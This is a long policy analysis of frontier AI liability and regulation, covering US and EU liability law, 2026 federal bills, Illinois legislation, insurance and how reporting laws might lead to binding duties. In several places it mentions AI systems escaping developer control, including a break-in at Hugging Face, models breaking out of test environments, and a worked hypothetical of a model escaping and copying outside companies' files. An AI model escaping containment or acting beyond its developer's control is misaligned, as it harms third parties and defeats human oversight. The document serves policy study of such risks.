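| Weil | The developer pays | Punitive damages for earlier near misses | Limits on punitive damages, and a reason to hide incidents |
| Ramakrishnan | The developer usually does not pay, but a malfunction may take the case to a jury | Checks by officials or neutral experts beforehand | The United States has no such system |
| Ball | It depends on the contract, or on whether a user was to blame | Collective insurance, or limits on liability for approved firms | The bystander never agreed to the terms |

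### A safety framework as evidence

Disclosure mandates can help plaintiffs, who can use the framework that each large developer must now publish to show that the developer foresaw a danger. If the developer wrote that its model might help people build computer worms, it can hardly argue that a worm was unforeseeable. The framework also shows which precautions the developer thought sensible and affordable, so skipping a test it lists looks careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a breach of a safety statute or of common industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Several developers' frameworks together could become such a standard, even for a developer whose own framework promised less.

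A broken promise can also support a claim of its own. Rose Cipollone's family could sue over promises in cigarette advertisements even where federal law barred claims about warnings. A business that bought access to a model because of its published safeguards could make a similar claim. The Raine family's amended complaint already uses OpenAI's published guidelines for its models in this way. It compares versions of the guidelines and alleges that the company replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to keep talking.

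The developer can use the same document in its defence. Evidence that it followed a demanding framework helps to show reasonable care, although a jury may still decide that the framework required too little. A vague framework is weak evidence of care, so negligence law partly offsets the incentive SB 53 gives developers to make vague promises.

### Europe drops one directive and keeps another

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to hand over evidence. If a provider had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, such as one in the AI Act, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused what the system did. Victims would still have had to prove fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew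 it that October.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, agreed in 2024, replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's own servers, but exempts free open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Victims must prove that a defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may only have to show that a defect is likely. The maker can also be liable for defects that arise later from updates or the system's own learning.

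In Europe, a family like the Garcias would therefore not have to argue about whether an app is a product, and the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. A hacked company could not claim under it, because only individuals can claim and purely financial losses aren't covered. In most countries, makers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may matter a great deal for a technology its makers don't fully understand.

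### Bills in Congress

The American equivalent is the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, and Hawley compared them with a toy car that breaks and injures a child, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Victims could sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, broken promises and strict liability, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

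The proposed AI LEAD Act resembles Superfund in two ways. If a developer is insolvent, a business that uses its AI system may be liable in the developer's place and could then try to recover the developer's share, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. It would limit the contract terms by which developers pass their liability to customers, which conflicts directly with Ball's approach.

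The break-ins of 2026 shifted attention from consumers to bystanders. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). None of these bills is law. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are preparing legislation that includes company liability (EconoTimes 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

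Two days after Trahan released the draft, a White House task force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents" or face unspecified consequences. Eastland links this warning to the administration's preference for existing law, but the demand is in effect a disclosure mandate with no statute behind it.

### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have done the opposite of the AI LEAD Act by protecting frontier developers from liability for death or serious injury to at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have included cases where a model helped someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A developer would have qualified only if it had published its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

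OpenAI supported the bill, telling Wired that the approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic came out against it in April 2026, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which required published safety and child-protection plans and incident reports, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress.

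Legal scholars mostly agreed with Anthropic. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law does not normally require victims of highly dangerous activities to show intent or recklessness, which are very hard to prove for AI. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. The bill required a safety plan but had no means of enforcing it.

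The theory behind such bargains is respectable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments can offer in return for outside audits and openness, because firms will reveal more if nobody can use the information against them. That would also address Ramakrishnan's worry about secrecy. But SB 3444 offered immunity in return for a plan that nobody had to check. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, earn their safe harbour by making safer loans, and pesticide makers must first satisfy the EPA.

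The bill would have removed the financial incentive to take ordinary care against harms above its damage threshold, much as preemption does for warnings on pesticide labels. Oddly, a careless developer would have been liable for $900 million of damage to a power grid but not for $1.1 billion.

OpenAI later changed its position on the bill. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, that requires yearly outside audits instead.

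### What insurers can price

Insurance works best for losses that are numerous, modest and unconnected. Suppose 10,000 businesses use chatbots, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of an error that costs $100,000. An insurer can expect about 100 claims a year totaling $10 million, so it can charge each business $1,000 plus a share of its own costs. But if all 10,000 rely on the same model and a faulty update causes the error at every business on the same day, the insurer owes $1 billion.

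That risk of simultaneous losses is one reason some insurers have drawn back from covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business cover. Specialists such as Munich Re and Armilla sell separate AI policies but assess the system first, as insurers of polluted land assess the site. Developers are harder to insure. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for AI risks, and that it and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to pay large claims.

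American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, a catastrophe that killed a million people, one of Weil's examples, would cause about $13 trillion in harm, far more than any developer could pay.

The nuclear industry offers one model for covering losses that a single firm could not pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident causes greater losses, the owners of all the reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress decides who pays for any losses beyond that. Ball suggests that something similar may eventually suit AI. Weil objects that capping liability makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to make developers careful. Weil adds that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody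 yet knows how to do the same for frontier AI.

The pool would also be much smaller, because there are more than 90 American reactors but only a handful of frontier developers. Five developers could raise $16 billion at $3.2 billion each, and possibly having to pay for a rival's accident would give each a reason to watch the others. To cover $13 trillion, however, each would owe $2.6 trillion. A government could require developers to carry proof of insurance, as oil tankers do, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. For losses above the insured amount, though, only precautions that the law requires before release would still affect a developer's choices.

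## US federal AI proposals and the White House accord, 2026

No federal statute sets safety requirements for releasing a frontier model. In 2026 members of Congress and one developer drafted bills that would, but none has become law. The first borrowed its reporting rules from the states, and the strongest would put government testers inside the companies.

Congress spent much of 2025 debating whether to stop states from regulating AI. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called the freeze "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. The White House kept pressing for a single national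 policy, issuing an executive order in December 2025 and recommendations to Congress in March 2026, according to CSIS.

### June and July: from reports to emergency orders

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its rules for frontier developers closely follow those of California, New York and Illinois. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Every six months it would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions were adequate, not just whether it had kept its own commitments. In return, for three years states could not enforce any law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. The draft drew opposition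 from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a shorter bill containing little more than the frontier rules. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers:

| Who | Extra duties |
|---|---|
| Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | A report on each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
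| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework and a yearly outside audit |
| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill fixes some weaknesses of the state laws. It counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face that California's law missed. Fines can reach $1 million per day of violation. A developer that saved $40 million by skipping promised tests would lose that saving after 40 days, if the government sued and won the maximum.

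Other parts of the bill are weaker than they look. A verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet estimate such chances to within a factor of ten, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts. The bill also sets no penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so covering a dangerous model below the threshold would take another act of Congress.

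Licensed verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Without some protection, there might be few firms willing to take the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But accountants and underwriters check share offerings carefully because investors can sue them, whereas an AI verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

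The main addition was a power to stop a model, which a commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, treats as the stick attached to "a visibility bill at heart". It would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and orders the developer to suspend or limit its development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
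2. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a fresh finding each time.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is an easier test for officials to meet than the "substantial evidence" standard in the chemicals law. But the section would become the only legal way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

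### September and October: the Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that by late August, one of the act's sponsors wanted to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face break-in.

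In mid-September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). A federal duty of care might help victims sue for negligence. But if only a federal agency could enforce the duty, it would work more like a very general safety standard. And if the bill overrode state injury law, victims could be worse off.

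Anthropic circulated its own draft to lawmakers, and Politico published details on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The government could then block a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The department would have to ask a judge for the block, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026).

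The numbers in Anthropic's draft come from California's SB 53, which uses them to determine what a company has to write about. The draft uses them to determine when the government may act, which is far more consequential. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

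Neely credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court can enforce. Requiring a judge's agreement would also make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. But under Anthropic's draft a developer could go ahead until a judge agreed with the government, while the FRONTIER Act would stop the model first and leave the dispute for afterward. Stopping first makes more sense for a risk that is imminent by definition.

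### Three bills in December

By early December three bills were the main contenders. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use, and hold the models to government safety standards.

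The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

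| Proposal | Disclosure, audits and tests | Power to block a model | Liability for harm | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Framework, model and incident reports. Licensed verifiers every six months | None known | Existing law | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Similar reports, a yearly audit, and verifiers for the largest firms | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Existing law for developers, near-immunity for verifiers | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
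| Senate draft (September) | Not known | Yes | A duty of care | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Registered evaluators, who report imminent risks | Through a judge, for listed risks | No new rule known | Overrides some |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Yes | No new rule known | Leaves stronger ones alone |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | No new rule known | Leaves stronger ones alone |
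| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | Frameworks, incident reports and government testers | Commerce Secretary | Developers pay for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Leaves stronger ones alone |

### The White House accord

While Congress was drafting legislation, the administration relied on agreements. The President's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which certain developers share a model with federal agencies before its public release, so that officials can assess its risks to national security and cybersecurity. The scheme may not be entirely voluntary in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the licence in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

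On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December a White House body called the SI Force set deadlines, one of which gives frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies that miss this deadline face no penalty. It falls one year before Illinois's requirement begins and three years before the end of 2029, when a slow-moving statute might still be in its first rounds of audits.

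Four weeks is also very little time compared with the July FRONTIER Act, which would have allowed a year from the day the government licensed its first verifier. No federal body licenses AI auditors yet, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine.

The SEC's voluntary programme on foreign bribes in the 1970s also rested on promises, but the agency was already suing companies that stayed out. The White House has no equivalent statute to enforce. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might still face a state lawsuit for misleading the public. The accord could also end with a change of policy, as President Biden's reporting order did.

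### Who sets the maximum

The hardest question in these bills is whether a federal law sets a minimum or a maximum. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. The draft's override of state law would probably have stopped New York from enforcing its deadline, and for three years no state could have set a shorter one. Without the override, developers would have had to obey both laws, which in practice means reporting within 72 hours.

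The July bill narrowed the override to transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but made it permanent. Stricter rules usually build on these requirements. The bill's wording would apparently have let California cap the computing power a developer uses for self-improving AI, as Senator Becker's bill proposes. But the state could not have required the reports or outside checks needed to tell whether the developer complied. California's carbon market could not have worked without mandatory emissions measurement. As partial compensation, state attorneys general could have received the federal incident reports and sued over violations.

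The July bill's override of state law also covered any state "requirement", the word in federal cigarette law that blocked some of Rose Cipollone's claims against the cigarette companies. But the bill exempted generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence suits would probably have survived.

Supporters of a federal override say that a developer trains a model once for the whole country and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the FRONTIER Act as a national framework in place of a patchwork of state rules (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and Senator Ted Cruz has made the same case. The burden looks small so far because the three state laws are so alike, but it would grow if states began to impose conflicting limits on training.

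The opponents object partly to the timing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the June draft depended on test methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. An override of state laws can take effect at once, but the federal system will take years to build, so for a time neither state nor federal rules might apply. In a joint letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Some Republicans agree, including Maloy of Utah, who said the SAFE bill leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

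The best argument for overriding state laws is political, because an override can win industry's support for a stronger federal law, as it did for the 2016 reform of TSCA. The December bills don't offer industry an override, and they have little Republican support. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of them, and Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. An override is easier to justify when the federal law contains real duties, as the TSCA reform did. A federal law that overrode the states but only required reports would give up the most, because states have so far been the first to add duties such as audits.

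### What moved Congress towards duties

The June draft already included reports and outside verifiers, so the break-ins that came to light that summer cannot explain them. These provisions came largely from the states. California and New York supplied most of the wording, and Illinois's legislature had passed its audit bill shortly before the draft appeared.

The incidents did more to change what Congress would consider next. When Jacobs announced the SAFE outline, she said that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cited developers' loss of control over AI agents. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is harder to attribute to the incidents. The Act's text runs to about sixteen pages and dates from 22 July, so the drafting may well have begun before the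 hack became known.

Company statements had the most influence on the proposed limits on the pace of AI development. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. The bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Schiff also welcomed the companies' calls for regulation. The influence of public opinion is harder to judge. A poll by the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, but the bills were already under way when it came out.

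Official reports seem to have contributed almost nothing to the case for binding duties. California had not yet published any figures from its reports, and Congress learned about the break-ins mainly from company announcements and the press. The groups that wrote to the Senate complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and gave this as a reason for binding standards. The gaps in disclosure therefore helped the case for duties more than the companies' disclosures to regulators did.

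## Writing a reporting law so that duties can follow

Official reports have done little to bring about the AI duties now before Congress, partly because the laws requiring those reports don't say what anyone should do next. Legislators could write the next steps into a reporting law. Research on why some policies become stricter and others are undone gives some idea of which steps would last.

### Policies that build their own support

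Political scientists call the effect of a policy on later politics "policy feedback". In a 1993 essay, Paul Pierson described two kinds: resource effects, which give people money or access that they will fight to keep, and interpretive effects, which change how people see the government and their own place in it. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, had both. It was running within a year of its passage in 1965, and pensioners have defended it ever since.

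Many policies never build that kind of support. The political scientist Eric Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer examined why in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013). Sometimes the benefits are spread too thinly. Sponsors of the Model Cities programme in the 1960s wanted to concentrate money on about a dozen poor cities, but Congress spread the same sum over 227 congressional districts, and nobody gained enough to defend it.

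Other reforms leave their opponents' institutions in place. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but kept the procedures that had created them, and loopholes returned. By contrast, when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set a date for closing the agency that had protected them from competition. In the wider set of cases in Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk*, the reforms that lasted had also broken up the old arrangements.

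The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was a deliberate attempt to use policy feedback, and it went badly. Its designers hoped that factories built with its tax credits would create voters who would protect American climate policy. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* found that counties with new clean-energy factories were no more likely to vote Democratic in 2024 than similar counties without them. Local leaders near two Ford battery plants mostly credited their states rather than the federal law. Opponents of the Michigan plant already lived nearby and could organise, while many of its future workers had not yet arrived. According to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*, fourteen House Republicans who had asked to keep the credits all voted in 2025 for a bill repealing them.

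A frontier AI reporting law starts with even less support, because it pays nobody. The people most likely to defend it are those who use the reports at work, such as auditors, researchers, insurers and state officials. Exporters defended the federal greenhouse gas reports because they used them in their work.

### Which obstacle to remove first

Climate researchers have turned these ideas into advice about the order of policies. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) observed that California and the European Union supported clean technology before they put a price on carbon. The early support made the technology cheaper and created companies with an interest in stricter rules. It also risked paying those companies too much and trapping governments in an inefficient policy.

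In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) identify four common obstacles to stricter policy and, for each, look for an early step that would weaken it. The last column of the table below extends their scheme to AI, which they did not discuss.

| Obstacle | Early step in climate policy | Possible counterpart for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power, which helped to make panels cheap | Public money for test methods, so that each test costs less |
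| Opposition from those who would pay | Subsidies created a renewable energy industry, and Germany spared more than 2,100 heavy power users part of the bill | Paid work for auditors, and lighter rules for small developers |
| Weak institutions | Germany moved renewable energy to its environment ministry in 2002, which then built up expertise | Staff and access to models before an agency has to judge them |
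| Competitors elsewhere that avoid the cost | California linked its carbon market with Quebec's | The same thresholds and report formats across states and countries |

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, found a consistent pattern of such sequences in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. But a country can adopt a carbon price and then leave it very low.

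*Sequencing, spending, and symbolism* (Lilliestam, Eckardt and Bersalli, 2025) followed 19 national carbon taxes that began too low to cut emissions much. Within five years, only Switzerland, France and Canada had raised theirs to a useful level as part of a climate plan, and all three had built the increases into the original design. By 2023 eight countries had done so, counting two that had decided on the increase but not yet made it, and some had taken decades.

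This is good evidence against starting with a weak rule and hoping it will be strengthened later. It is weaker evidence for scheduling increases in advance, since the governments that wrote increases into law may have been more determined to begin with. Schedules can also fail. France stopped its carbon tax increases after the Yellow Vest protests of 2018, Ireland skipped several planned increases, and Canada scrapped its consumer carbon charge in 2025.

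### Features to write in at the start

Officials can base a rule on firms' reports only if the reports let them compare one firm with another, as they could with lenders' APRs and the weight of factories' emissions. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that included public safety reports. In a clause-by-clause review, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that such reports would need a fixed list of contents, a filing schedule, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and an unredacted copy for the regulator. A law could already require companies to report some countable measures, such as the hours outsiders spent testing a model and the time the company took to contain an incident. But reporting any number gives firms a reason to improve the number instead of safety, which was also a weakness of measuring factory emissions by weight.

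The usual weakness of verification is that the firm chooses and pays its own checker. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and whose work was spot-checked. Auditors under the old system had routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit. The new auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI law could copy this design. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are about five leading developers, government staff might do the assessments themselves, which could be quicker than creating a private auditing profession. They would still need expertise that is now concentrated inside the companies.

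**Power to make rules.** An agency that receives reports should be able to impose requirements based on them, which California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do under SB 53. The power is of little use if the burden of proof is too high, as the EPA found when it tried to ban asbestos. A later administration can also undo an agency's rules, so California's legislature eventually wrote several of its agencies' climate measures into statute. An agency that can easily update its standards can also easily come under the influence of the firms that know the most, and whoever designs the tests largely decides what the law means. Public consultation slows the agency down but makes that influence easier to see.

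If a statute sets the date when a later duty begins, supporters don't have to pass another law to create the duty, and opponents have to pass one to stop it. What happens if the government misses the date matters at least as much. Under the 1984 waste law, a late EPA standard meant a ban. Under OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, the government would evaluate top models before release, but the developer could release anyway if the evaluation ran late, so the rule would be weakest when the evaluators were busiest. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension instead. Congress can still move a date, as it did when it postponed the methane charge to 2034.

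**Triggers.** A trigger makes a duty depend on an event. When Switzerland introduced its carbon tax, parliament cut the proposed rate by two-thirds but agreed to a schedule of increases that would apply if emissions fell too slowly. The tax soon rose above the rate first proposed. In an AI law, the trigger could be an incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, or a capability, such as being able to give a novice working instructions for making a pathogen. Defining the trigger is the hard part. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A trigger also gives firms a reason to hide the event.

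**Expiry dates** force legislators to reconsider a law. California's carbon market has come up for renewal twice, and each time legislators bargained over its terms. But an expiry date on a reporting duty mainly helps opponents, who only have to wait. A 2015 federal law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress hadn't renewed it. Expiry dates are more useful for technical thresholds, which go out of date quickly, and for any override of state laws.

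The Institute for Security and Technology describes reports and audits as a "detection layer" and liability as the "consequence layer". A law can include both and still encourage candid reporting. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the cause of an air crash, but nobody may use them as evidence in a damages suit. Victims can still sue the airline and prove the facts themselves. The same rule would suit AI incident reports better than giving the developer immunity.

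### One incident under three laws

Suppose a reporting law takes effect in January. On 1 June, a developer discovers that a model has escaped its test system and copied files from three outside companies. Nobody is hurt, and the companies spend $4 million on repairs. The developer plans to release the model on 1 August and a new one every four months after that.

Three possible versions of the law all count the escape as an incident, require a report within 72 hours and leave lawsuits unaffected. The basic version requires nothing more. Another also requires an independent audit by 31 December each year and gives the developer 90 days to correct any failures.

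In the third version, a loss of control triggers a hold, and the developer may not release the model or use it more widely until the model passes a containment test. The agency has 5 days to choose a tester, the tester has 30 days to finish, and the agency then has 10 days to rule. The hold ends 60 days after the report unless the agency finds in writing that the danger continues, and the developer can ask a judge to lift the hold sooner.

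| Date | Reporting only | Reporting and dated audits | Reporting and a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | The agency has the report but cannot order anything | The same | The hold begins |
| 19 July | No further step is due | No further step is due | Last day for the agency to rule on the test |
| 1 August | The developer may release the model | The developer may release the model | The developer may release it only if it has passed or a judge has lifted the hold |
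| 3 August | No further step is due | No further step is due | The hold ends unless the agency has extended it |
| 31 December | No further step is due | The auditor reports on the incident and the developer's response | No further step is due |
| 31 March | No further step is due | The Attorney General can seek a fine if failures remain | No further step is due |

Under the basic version, the Attorney General could act only if the report was late or false. Legislators could respond with a new law requiring audits, but Illinois set its first audits for 18 months after its governor signed the bill. With the same delay, even a law signed the following June would start audits in December of the next year. By then, the developer would have released seven models, including the one that escaped.

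The audit comes five months after the release, too late to affect it, but the auditor looks at more than one model and might find two earlier escapes that nobody reported. The trigger takes effect in time if somebody has a meaningful containment test ready in June. Without one, a pass proves little and a failure may be arbitrary. If the agency does nothing, the trigger delays the developer by two days.

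The hacked companies could sue for their $4 million under every version, although courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. An audit or a containment test would give them better evidence of carelessness than the developer's own report.

If the developer expects the model to fail the test, it expects reporting the escape to cost it two months of sales, or $200 million at $100 million a month. If it also sees a 30 percent chance that somebody will expose a cover-up, hiding the escape is cheaper unless the penalty is above about $670 million. If strong whistleblower protection raised that chance to 70 percent, a penalty of about $290 million would be enough. A law under which reports can trigger costly duties therefore needs much larger fines for concealment than for the incident itself, and far larger ones than SB 53 allows.

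### Where comparisons with older industries fail

Frontier AI rules would cover far fewer firms than environmental rules do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American frontier developers. Researchers could test state planning laws on thousands of factories, but ten companies are too few for such a test. Anonymous incident totals also conceal little when readers can guess which company each incident came from. A few rich firms can organise against a rule more easily than the public can organise for it. But an agency could inspect all these firms, which the EPA could never do with factories.

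AI also changes faster than any chemical did, so a threshold can miss its target within a year or two. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) describes a similar problem with the cost threshold in SB 1047. One forecast had the cost of a 10^26-operation training run falling from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The bill let officials adjust its computing threshold but not its $100 million cost threshold, so it would have covered fewer models of the same size over time.

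Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead, such as those that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research. Such a law would cover a developer's small models, its internal use of models and its security. It would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply, so a capability trigger for everyone else would still be useful.

Lawsuits are also less effective against AI developers than they were against asbestos makers, because one catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Duties that apply before release therefore matter more.

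People also tend to choose historical examples in which something dramatic happened. Patashnik and Zelizer cite the same complaint about research on policy feedback, which has concentrated on cases where feedback occurred. Policy feedback theory may also be dated. Patashnik notes in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* that it developed when American parties were much less polarised and new programmes could become established more easily. The history of steamboat regulation tempers hopeful accounts of rules that tighten over time. Congress passed safety acts in 1838, 1852 and 1871, and boilers kept exploding throughout. Those explosions were at least public, whereas an AI system can escape a test environment without anyone outside the company noticing.

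### The case for staying with disclosure

A bad duty imposed early can last for decades. In 1865 Britain began requiring someone to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, at first with a red flag, and it did not exempt light vehicles until 1896. *How long do policy changes matter* estimates that half of the policies that pass are still in place about 50 years later. If AI rules last that long, a mistaken rule written in 2027 could still be in force after the technology it was written for is gone.

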